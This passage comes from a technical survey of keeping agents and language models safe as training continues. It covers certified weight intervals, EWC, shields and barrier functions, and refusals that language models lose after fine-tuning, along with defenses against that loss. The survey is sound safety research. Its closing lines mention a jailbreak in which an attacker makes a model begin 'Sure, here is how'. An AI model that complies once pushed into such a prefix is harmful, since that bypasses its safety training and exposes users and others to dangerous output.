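The last step is to clip each weight to its allowed interval. If a weight starts at 2, the interval has a half-width of 0.3, and a gradient step takes the weight to 2.7, the algorithm resets it to 2.3. EWC penalises a weight for moving away from its old value, but a strong enough gradient can still move it any distance. SafeAdapt applies no penalty inside the interval and never lets the weight leave it.

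Step 4 is the hard part because a box contains infinitely many policies, so the algorithm cannot test each one. Instead, it uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network rather than single numbers. Suppose that in one state, the score of a safe action is a single weight with value 2, and the score of the only unsafe action is another weight with value 1. With half-widths of 0.3, the safe score lies between 1.7 and 2.3 and the unsafe score between 0.7 and 1.3. The lowest safe score is above the highest unsafe score, so every policy in the box scores the safe action higher. With half-widths of 0.6, the ranges are 1.4 to 2.6 and 0.4 to 1.6, which overlap, so the check fails.

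The algorithm searches for a good box by gradient descent, so it needs a measure of safety that varies smoothly. It uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, the most probable action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(M+1)$ and the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 0.75. A total above 0.5 would not be enough, because at 0.6 each safe action might have a probability of 0.2 and the unsafe one 0.4, making the unsafe action the most probable.

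The algorithm then makes the box as large as it can while the worst policy inside it still passes the safety check in the worst state. It maximises the sum of $\log \alpha_i$, which equals the log of the box's volume up to a constant. If any half-width $\alpha_i$ were zero, this sum would be minus infinity, so every weight can still change at least slightly. The search alternates between widening the box and raising a multiplier that penalises failed checks, much as Lagrangian PPO does with its cost limit.

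*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for finding such boxes and applied it to supervised tasks such as image recognition and hate-speech detection. A classifier's test images stay the same when its weights change, so checking a fixed sample can give a probabilistic guarantee, but a reinforcement learning agent with new weights may visit different states, which a sample from the old policy could miss. SafeAdapt therefore checks every dangerous state, including those the old policy would never reach.

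### What the grid-world experiments found

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with unrestricted PPO, each over ten random seeds. Every agent had to learn a second task after a source policy had become fully safe on the first. In Frozen Lake, an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, and in Poisoned Apple, it earns 1 for each good apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one. The table gives means and standard deviations after training on the second task, except in the source rows, which show the policy before that training.

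| Game and method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen Lake** | | | | |
| Source policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted PPO | 0.88 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.49 | 0.30 ± 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 ± 0.30 | 1.00 |
| **Poisoned Apple** | | | | |
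| Source policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Unrestricted PPO | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| EWC | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.02 ± 0.32 | 0.86 ± 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt was the only method that stayed safe in every dangerous state, and it learned the new tasks as well as unrestricted PPO did. The theorem guarantees its perfect safety scores on the old task if the theorem's assumptions hold, so the informative result is that SafeAdapt could still learn the new tasks within the box.

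One bad choice can make an agent unsafe. In Frozen Lake, unrestricted PPO still chose a safe action in 88% of dangerous states, which is consistent with one mistake in eight states. Yet only 10% of its episodes were safe, presumably because the mistake was on its route. EWC's results are consistent with five agents making one mistake each and five making none.

SafeAdapt protects safety on earlier tasks, but it preserves skill only incidentally. In Frozen Lake, one of its ten agents no longer reached the old goal, although it never fell into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, which roughly corresponds to collecting one good apple instead of two. That is no better than unrestricted PPO, and EWC did slightly better at 1.02.

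A second experiment used Frozen Lakes of three sizes, each with a diagonal layout. Unrestricted PPO chose unsafely in about half of the dangerous states and had no safe episodes at any size. The other two methods did as follows:

| Lake and method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
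| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6, EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On larger lakes, EWC made safe choices in a larger share of dangerous states, but fewer of its episodes were safe. This is probably because the route is longer and passes more holes. If an agent has a 79% chance of choosing safely in each dangerous state and meets eight of them, its chance of making no mistake is about 15%.

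The 8×8 result for SafeAdapt is the first sign that the box can restrict learning. The reported reward of 0.88 ± 0.33 fits seven successes in eight runs but is impossible for ten runs that each earn 0 or 1. Anisimov and colleagues list ten seeds, so two runs may be missing, possibly because the algorithm found no safe box in them.

The experiments show convincingly that EWC offers no guarantee, but it can probably do better than these results suggest. Anisimov and colleagues report results for only one $\lambda$, 5,000, in both games. EWC earned the maximum reward on every new Frozen Lake, so a stronger penalty might have kept more of the old behaviour without lowering that reward. They also estimated EWC's parameter importances from up to 1,000 states seen in ordinary training, while SafeAdapt had the full list of dangerous states. A fairer baseline would apply a direct KL penalty on those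 same dangerous states. The source policy's extra safety training probably also made it very certain of its safe choices, which weakens EWC's protection.

### Where the guarantee stops

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task. In Poisoned Apple, the source policy was provably safe on the old layout, but it completed the new task with a reward of −0.04, which suggests that it ate one good apple and one poisoned one. The method also does not prevent an agent from walking into new holes while it learns where they are. Anisimov and colleagues report only reward and success on the new tasks, so the safety of the final policies there is unknown.

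The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, a policy that gives the safe actions a total probability of 0.76 passes the check, but an agent that sampled its actions from that policy would act unsafely on 24% of visits. This is a serious limit for continual learning, because an agent that resumes training when an old task returns has to explore, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

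Labelling actions by their effect on the next step works in a grid world because nothing there has momentum. A car approaching a wall at 100 km/h may be several steps from a crash and already unable to stop. Every action is then unsafe, which breaks the method's assumption that each dangerous state has at least one safe action. The labels would have to mark the earlier decision not to brake as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving such labels from a shield, a program that checks actions while the agent runs and can account for more than one step.

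Someone must also be able to list the dangerous states. For a robot with 17 sensor readings, splitting each reading into just ten ranges gives $10^{17}$ combinations. The grid worlds, by contrast, have at most 64 squares. Anisimov and colleagues tested policies with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units.

The interval check becomes less useful in larger networks because it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose an internal value $h$ lies between 1 and 2, the safe action's score is $h + 0.5$ and the unsafe action's score is $h$. The safe score is always higher, but the check compares the range 1.5 to 2.5 with the range 1 to 2 and fails because they overlap. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the certified box shrinks as the network gets deeper. *InTAct* (2025), which uses intervals to prevent forgetting in image classifiers, applies them only to the final classifier layers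 because the bounds would be too conservative across a whole vision transformer.

A valid box can leave no room to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that a region containing only the starting weights satisfies every safety requirement but prevents any update. Learning can also be impossible because the tasks conflict. For example, in a Frozen Lake where the agent observes only its position, the only route to the new goal might cross a square that was a hole in the old task. No policy in the box enters that square, so the agent can't learn to reach the goal. Anisimov and colleagues avoided this by including a task label in Frozen Lake. If the label is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, the weights that multiply it have no effect on the old task, so the agent can change them freely. Poisoned Apple has no label, but the agent can see where the apples are.

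Each further task narrows the box. If the first task allows a weight to lie between 1.7 and 2.3 and the second between 2.0 and 2.4, the weight has to stay between 2.0 and 2.3 for the policy to be safe on both. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues handle a sequence of tasks by taking this overlap. They also suggest ways to keep the box larger, such as computing one region for several tasks together if some old data is still available, or using importance weights to decide which ranges should be narrow. SafeAdapt has so far been tested on only one change of task, so we don't yet know how quickly the box shrinks over a longer sequence.

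A related method, CertAlign, aims to preserve the agent's behaviour on the old task in general. Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, again restrict updates to a certified region of weights. They tested CertAlign in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, and found that it was the only adaptation method that preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice. They describe its ability to learn the new task only as "non-trivial".

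Lunar Lander is a harder test than a grid world because the craft has momentum and its position and speed vary continuously. A safety proof for a finite set of positions and speeds does not by itself cover the values between them.

### Testing the policy or checking its actions

If the old task is available in simulation, the simplest alternative is to test the retrained policy there before using it. If 3,000 independent episodes produce no violations, a tester can be 95% confident that the policy violates the limit in fewer than one episode in a thousand. This method works for any network and any amount of drift. Anisimov and colleagues object that such tests are resource-intensive, and the tester has to repeat them after every update. The reliability of the results also depends on how closely the simulator matches the real machine.

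A shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that is unsafe. The agent's weights can then change freely, because the shield blocks any unsafe actions the new weights would produce. Anisimov and colleagues criticise this approach because it depends on a program that has to intervene while the agent runs, and because it can hide that the policy has forgotten how to act safely.

The second problem is easy to monitor. An operator can count how often the shield intervenes and compare that with the count from the agent's previous visit to the same task. If it has risen from 2 interventions per thousand steps to 200, the policy has forgotten a lot, even if the cost is still zero.

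SafeAdapt's labels would be enough to build a simple shield for the old task. Before each move, a program could look up which actions are unsafe in the current state and restrict the policy to the rest. This would give the same guarantee without limiting the weights, and the guarantee would hold even if the agent explored. The grid-world experiments do not compare SafeAdapt with such a shield. Certifying the weights is still worthwhile when the labels are available only during training, when an extra check would take too long, or when the developer hands the network to users who might remove the shield.

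In physical systems with smooth motion, a barrier function can do a similar job. It assigns each state a safety margin $h(s)$, which is positive when the system is safe, and the controller rejects any action that would use up too much of the margin at once:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

For a car following a truck, the margin might be the gap minus the distance the car needs to stop. With a margin of 10 metres and $\kappa = 0.2$, the next state must have a margin of at least 8 metres, and the one after that at least 6.4. The margin can shrink but never falls below zero, so the car starts braking early. This condition accounts for momentum, which SafeAdapt's one-step labels do not, but it needs a model that predicts the next state, and a model of a dry road would overstate the margin on ice.

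Ganie and Jagannathan combined barrier functions with a penalty on forgetting in 2024. The two complement each other because the barrier keeps the current action safe, while the penalty preserves a policy that already tends to choose safe actions, so the barrier has less to correct.

### Constraints on parameters

A much earlier method also put hard limits on a policy's parameters over a sequence of tasks. In the method of Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, each task $t$ has its own parameters $\alpha_t$, which the agent builds from a set of components shared by all tasks. Each task also has safety constraints of the form

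$$A_t\,\alpha_t \le b_t$$

For example, suppose a motor's force equals one parameter times the position error. If the error never exceeds 2 metres and the force must not exceed 10 newtons, the parameter must be at most 5. After each round of learning, the algorithm updates the parameters without constraints and then projects them to values that satisfy the constraints of every task seen so far. Updating the shared components therefore can't move an old task's parameters out of their safe range.

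SafeAdapt's box also consists of linear constraints, such as a weight being no less than 1.7 and no more than 2.3. Bou Ammar and colleagues expected an engineer to supply the constraints, which is feasible for a simple controller whose parameters have a known physical meaning. SafeAdapt has to compute them because nobody can write down by hand which values of a neural network's weights are safe.

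The 2015 paper also proves a limit on regret, the agent's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Over $R$ rounds, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{R}$, so the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 rounds, the bound on that average is a tenth of its value after 100 rounds. The bound concerns performance and depends on assumptions such as approximating each round's loss by a linear function. Safety depends instead on the projection and on the engineer having specified the right constraints.

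Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method on a mass on a spring, a pole balanced on a cart and a simulated quadrotor drone, with ten variants of each. On the quadrotor, it reached parameters that satisfied the constraints after one observation of a task, while two methods without constraints needed 545 and 510. This shows that the projection works as intended, though methods that ignore the constraints would not be expected to satisfy them quickly.

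### Constraints that follow the conditions

The methods so far either assume that conditions stay fixed or need an accurate model of the new conditions. LILAC+, the highway-merging method that Tomashevskiy introduced in 2026, instead tightens its rules on gaps and closing speeds when it forecasts riskier traffic. It bases the forecasts on how often each condition has followed another.

LILAC+ also checks whether the agent can keep up. It divides the speed at which conditions are predicted to change by the fastest change that the agent has recently handled without a fallback action:

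$$\rho = \frac{\text{required speed of adaptation}}{\text{speed the agent has managed}}$$

If the forecast shows conditions shifting by 0.6 over three steps and the agent has managed at most 0.1 per step, $\rho$ is 2 and the rules become stricter. A high predicted risk or a $\rho$ above 1 also reduces the share of the safety budget the agent may use at each step. The agent then replaces any action that breaks the current rules with an allowed one.

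Each action is guaranteed to satisfy the rules if at least one allowed action exists, but this keeps the agent safe only if the forecast is accurate and the rules correctly describe what is dangerous. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that sudden or unfamiliar changes can break these conditions. In his main test, the agent still averaged about 1.6 violations per run, even though every action was checked against the rules. Because LILAC+ has no anchor, it would suit a car that faces new traffic every day better than a robot that returns to the same three jobs.

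### Matching the method to the requirement

| Requirement | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low average cost, with occasional violations acceptable | A cost in training, with a forgetting penalty if tests show that it helps | A cost signal |
| A measured, very low violation rate on an old task | Testing before each return | An accurate simulator of that task |
| No unsafe choices on an old task, without checks at run time | SafeAdapt | A full list of unsafe actions, a small network and no exploration |
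| No unsafe actions while the agent learns or explores | Shield | Reliable safety checks for the current task and a safe alternative action |
| Safe motion in a system with momentum | Barrier function | An accurate model of the dynamics |
| Limits on a simple controller across many tasks | Projection, as in the 2015 method | Parameter limits from an engineer |
| Limits that have to follow changing conditions | LILAC+ | Accurate forecasts and a safe fallback action |

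The best choice depends heavily on the task, as the running robots in the Vanderbilt studies show. SafeAdapt currently cannot cover them because their states are continuous. They have momentum, so one-step labels would come too late, and losing a leg invalidates any model of the intact body. If exceeding the speed limit were dangerous, the most practical option would probably be a controller outside the learned policy that measures speed and cuts motor power early enough, with separate settings for each body. EWC could still help by preserving a gait that rarely triggers the cutoff.

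## Retaining safe behaviour in language models trained by sequential reinforcement learning

Developers usually train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It may then go through reinforcement learning on maths, coding or other tasks. Every stage changes the same weights, so a model that refused to explain how to build a weapon may comply after a maths stage, even though the maths data contained nothing about weapons.

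In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. Much of the evidence on lost refusals comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy fixed answers. Those results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for answers it writes itself.

### Measuring safety without a cost

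Unlike the simulated robots, a language model usually receives one reward at the end of an answer, with no separate cost signal or formal limit. Developers instead give the model a set of harmful test prompts and measure how often it complies, which many papers call the attack success rate.

A model's rate of harmful responses can rise after ordinary training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. On AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, the rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

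A low harmful-response rate is ambiguous, like a low cost for a robot that barely moves, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense never gives a harmful answer. Evaluations therefore also need to measure general ability and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Testing the model on the same prompts before and after each stage gives the equivalent of cost forgetting, which was 10.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5.

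### KL on current prompts and on earlier ones

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy. One common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. As *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* points out, GRPO averages its KL penalty over prompts from the current task:

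$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Forgetting depends on how far the model has drifted on earlier prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of harmful request 99% of the time, and maths training lowers this to 20%. If we treat refusing or complying as a single choice, the second formula gives a KL divergence of about 1.54 on those requests. The maths batches contain no such requests, so the first formula does not measure this change. It also penalises changes to the model's maths answers, even though the purpose of the stage is to change those answers. The two formulas take the divergence in opposite directions, but this matters less here because either direction would give a large value on the harmful requests.

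The paper proves a bound on forgetting that uses the second quantity. Let $\eta$ be the average reward on an earlier task, $B$ the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token along answers that the old model writes to earlier prompts. Then

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})-\eta(\pi_\theta)| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

The proof first bounds the change in average reward by $B$ times the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that distance in terms of the KL divergence, which for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, $H\bar D$.

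The proof works for any bounded score of a complete answer, so it also applies to safety. If a judge scores harmful answers 1 and all others 0, then $B=1$ and the bound limits the rise in the harmful-response rate. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the bound guarantees a rise of at most 5 percentage points only if $\bar D$ is at most 0.000005. When $\bar D$ is 0.002, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out. This limit on $\bar D$ is still much less strict than the one for a cost at every step, because each answer is scored only once.

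Averaging divergence over tokens can hide a serious change, just as averaging over states can. If the first token decides whether the model refuses and has the divergence of 1.54 from the example above, but the later tokens do not change, the average over 1,000 tokens is only 0.0015. Reporting the total divergence for each answer would make such changes easier to see.

### Penalising changes to the weights that moved most

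To avoid storing earlier prompts, *RL Forgets!* replaces the KL divergence on them with a penalty on the weights. Its method, Continual Policy Optimization, is unrelated to Constrained Policy Optimization, although both use the abbreviation CPO. It works as follows:

1. Train on the first task without a penalty.
2. Measure how far each weight moved during the task. In each weight matrix or vector, add the weights that moved most to a protected set $S$.
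3. On the next task, add a penalty on changes to the protected weights, where $\tilde\theta$ holds their values at the end of the previous task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$$

4. Repeat after every task. The protected set never shrinks.

The method uses the distance each weight moves during training as a substitute for its Fisher information, which avoids the separate calculation that EWC needs. A weight with a large Fisher value has large log-probability gradients, and policy-gradient training multiplies those gradients by the advantage, so the weight tends to move further. The paper derives this relation for plain stochastic gradient descent, assuming that the other influences on movement do not vary too much between important and unimportant weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which would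 weaken the relation.

The penalty uses the absolute change in each weight, whereas EWC uses the squared change. If a weight is anchored at 1 and the new task's loss is $(\theta-3)^2/2$, the loss gradient at the anchor has magnitude 2. An absolute penalty of strength 2.5 is large enough to keep the weight at 1. A squared penalty with $\lambda=2.5$ has zero gradient at the anchor, so the weight moves to 1.57. Such small movements can add up across millions of weights.

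The experiments used the 2, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process text and images. Each model was trained in turn on medical images, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. GSPO in the table is a later relative of GRPO and has no KL term. "When learned" is the accuracy on each task just after training on it, averaged over the five tasks, and "at the end" is the average accuracy on all five after the last one.

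| Size and method | When learned (%) | At the end (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2B** | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| GRPO, no KL | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| GRPO, current-task KL | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 65.3 | 53.8 | 11.5 |
| **4B** | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, no KL | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
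| GRPO, current-task KL | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |
| **8B** | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.6 | 42.6 | 20.0 |
| GRPO, no KL | 66.1 | 56.6 | 9.5 |
| GSPO | 69.4 | 55.6 | 13.8 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.2 | 67.5 | 1.8 |

*RL Forgets!* reports mixed results for the current-task KL penalty, although it concludes that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. With the penalty, the 4B model learned almost as much and lost 6.5 points instead of 10.9. The 2B model also lost less, but it had learned 7 points less to begin with and finished slightly lower than it did without the penalty. The argument that this penalty is measured on the wrong prompts is sound, but the penalty still gave some protection, perhaps because the five tasks have a good deal in common. Refusing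 a harmful request has much less in common with solving a maths problem, so the penalty may protect refusals less.

Continual Policy Optimization did very well on the two larger models but less well on the 2B model, where its final navigation accuracy was 23.7%. GSPO's was close to that at 20.6%, down from 68.0% when it learned the task.

A further test on the 4B model examined the two parts of the method separately. Final accuracy was 55.9% with GSPO alone, 56.2% with the absolute penalty on randomly chosen weights, 57.4% with a squared penalty on the weights that moved most, and 67.3% with the full method. The weak result for the squared penalty suggests that EWC, which also uses one, may work poorly on large models. However, at the same $\lambda$, a squared penalty restrains small changes much less than an absolute one, so the comparison is fair only if $\lambda$ is tuned well for each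 penalty separately.

These scores all measure accuracy rather than harmful responses. The method also starts with an empty protected set, so nothing protects previously learned refusals during the first task. A developer could address this by protecting the weights that changed most during safety training.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Several earlier studies found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL Forgets!* criticises their tests as too easy. One study used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining, and another used a single jigsaw task. In the paper's own experiments, reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting, but the loss was still large. GRPO and GSPO without a penalty lost 9 to 15 points, while supervised fine-tuning lost 20 to 22.

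Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, offer a theoretical explanation. They treat the model's output as a mixture of old and new behaviour, with a share $\beta$ for the old. If the two never overlap and the model already represents the new behaviour correctly, the loss from supervised training on new examples alone is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

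This is 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0 at $\beta=0$, so training pushes the old behaviour out completely, even if the model still represents it perfectly. They model reinforcement learning as matching a target that contains a share $\alpha$ of old behaviour. If the model represents both behaviours correctly, the loss is

$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

which is lowest at $\beta=\alpha$, so the old behaviour keeps its share.

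The favourable result depends on the target including the old behaviour. A reward for correct maths answers does not measure refusals, so only regularisation towards a reference model can include them in the target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that in TTT-Discover, a reward-seeking method, the share of old behaviour can collapse if this regularisation is too weak.

Even a good target may fail to preserve old behaviour that rarely appears in training. If refusals make up 1% of outputs and each batch has 64 answers, about 53% of batches contain no refusals. Replaying old examples helps. In supervised training, replay also changes the optimum, so if 5% of the examples are old, the old behaviour keeps a 5% share. However, the theory does not account for prompts, and a real model can always refuse harmful requests while never refusing maths questions. The theory therefore supports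 including harmful prompts in later training but cannot predict a refusal rate.

### Penalties in supervised fine-tuning

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents forgetting in Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on financial questions (FinQA) or science questions using supervised fine-tuning, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the reverse KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$, between the model and a frozen copy of the original. They measured general ability as the average score on five benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, maths, coding and instruction-following, which was 78.0 before training.

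| Task | λ | Accuracy on the new task (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| FinQA | 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| FinQA | 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| FinQA | 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

No setting gave a good balance between learning and retention. On FinQA, the strongest penalty did the most damage to general ability, and the model could no longer solve any of the coding problems. Like GRPO's penalty, this one compared the two models only on answers in the fine-tuning task, so it could miss changes in how the model behaved on other tasks. The test covers only three penalty strengths and does not measure safety.

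Bach and colleagues did measure safety, again under supervised fine-tuning. They trained three models first on general instructions, then on maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the checkpoints after each stage and over three seeds. The first three columns use AdvBench, and the last uses HarmBench, which has a wider range of attacks.

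| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 27.7 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 31.0 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.2 |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The KL penalty, which compared the model with its original safety-trained version, made almost no difference. EWC halved the rate on Qwen2.5 and helped slightly on the other two. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama less safe and cite the AdvBench figures, but those figures improved from 44.2% to 40.2% with EWC. Only the HarmBench figure is worse, by 3.2 points, which is small compared with EWC's standard deviation of 6.7.

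One proposed method computes the gradient for each training example and keeps the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. Gradients tend to be large when the model's usual long answer differs most from a terse target answer. Part of the benefit may come from training on less data, since random selection also beat EWC on Llama and Qwen3. Choosing by gradient size still gave a much lower rate than choosing at random.

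Parameter importances computed on maths answers may do little to protect refusals. A developer who wants to keep refusals should compute the Fisher values on harmful prompts, using answers generated by the safety-trained model.

### Projecting out conflicting gradients

Gradient projection removes the part of an update that would affect earlier behaviour selected for protection. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to protect general ability during safety training. The same operation could instead protect safe behaviour during later training.

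They collect a small set of examples for each ability they want to keep, with one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness in the main version. Every few steps they compute the gradient of the loss on each set and turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$. They then subtract from the safety gradient $g$ everything that lies along those vectors:

$$\tilde g = g - U U^\top g$$

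If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the ability gradient points along (1, 0), the projection removes the first component and the update uses (0, 4). To a first approximation, this step leaves the ability loss unchanged. The projection also removes components that would have improved the ability, unlike the robot-arm method of Josifovski and colleagues, which intervenes only when two gradients conflict.

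Sun and colleagues tested the method with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on recorded pairs of better and worse answers. DPO is related to reinforcement learning, but the model does not generate new answers during training. The table gives unweighted averages of the published scores on four safety benchmarks and six benchmarks of general ability.

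| Model and training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with projection | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection recovered roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the lost ability with almost no change in average safety, but some individual safety scores were lower than with ordinary training. On Llama, the score on the WildChat safety benchmark rose from 15.8 to 59.4 with ordinary training but only to 45.8 with projection.

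The paper's headline result is less informative. With projection, the "average gain" rises from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. These figures average the relative change on each benchmark, which gives heavy weight to SimpleQA, a factual quiz on which the original models scored only 3.33 and 1.90. SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement on Qwen, and without it the improvement on Llama disappears. Sun and colleagues do advise readers to look at the individual scores.

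The formula assumes a plain gradient step, but Adam's rescaling can push the update back into the directions that the projection removed. In a small supervised test with a different set of protected directions, Chavan and colleagues found that 69% of the total weight change still fell in those directions when they projected the gradient before applying Adam. Projecting Adam's final update instead eliminated the change in those directions.

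Subspace Tuning needs no examples of earlier behaviour. It ranks the directions in each weight matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, protects the top 99%, and lets training change only the rest. When the new task was FinQA, the general ability score rose from 81.0 to 82.3 with Subspace Tuning but fell to 23.7 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task was about the same with both methods. The tests did not include harmful prompts, so they do not show whether refusals lie in the protected directions.

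A further difficulty with using Sun and colleagues' projection to protect refusals is that the average gradient is zero at a minimum of the refusal loss, so there is nothing to project out. A large enough step can still raise the loss, because the loss curves upwards around the minimum. EWC's Fisher values estimate that curvature, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Testing refusals across reinforcement learning stages

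None of these five papers tests whether an EWC-type penalty preserves safety across several stages of reinforcement learning. None compares harmful-response rates before and after reinforcement learning on other goals, with and without a KL penalty. Their reinforcement learning results concern accuracy, and their results on models losing refusal behaviour come from supervised fine-tuning.

The closest evidence on whether later training preserves safe behaviour comes from the two-stage safety training of Sun and colleagues. On Llama, adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning raised the score on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 97.3 to 99.9, but lowered the score on a stereotype benchmark from 89.1 to 72.6. On Qwen, the stereotype score barely changed, falling from 100 to 99.6. A later stage can therefore weaken one kind of safe behaviour while strengthening another, and the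 effect differs between models. Both stages used safety data, so these results don't show what a maths or coding stage would do.

A fairly simple direct test would take one safety-trained model and run reinforcement learning on maths, then coding, then tool use, under four conditions: no penalty, a KL penalty on current prompts, a KL penalty on stored harmful prompts, and EWC with importances estimated from those stored prompts. After each stage, researchers would measure harmful responses, refusals of harmless requests and task accuracy. They would also use harmful prompts kept out of training to test whether the protection extends to new attacks.

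A KL penalty on stored harmful prompts seems the most promising of the four methods. The usual objections to keeping old data are weaker here, because a developer can write a few hundred harmful prompts without using private data. The safety-trained model needs to answer them only once, because the divergence in the bound is averaged over the old model's answers. At each later update, the developer can compare the old and current models' token probabilities on a sample of those answers.

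If an attacker gets the model to begin with "Sure, here is how", this anchor's penalty would not control the text that follows, because that text lies outside the stored refusals. To cover this case, the developer would need to add stored examples in which the model starts to comply and then stops.
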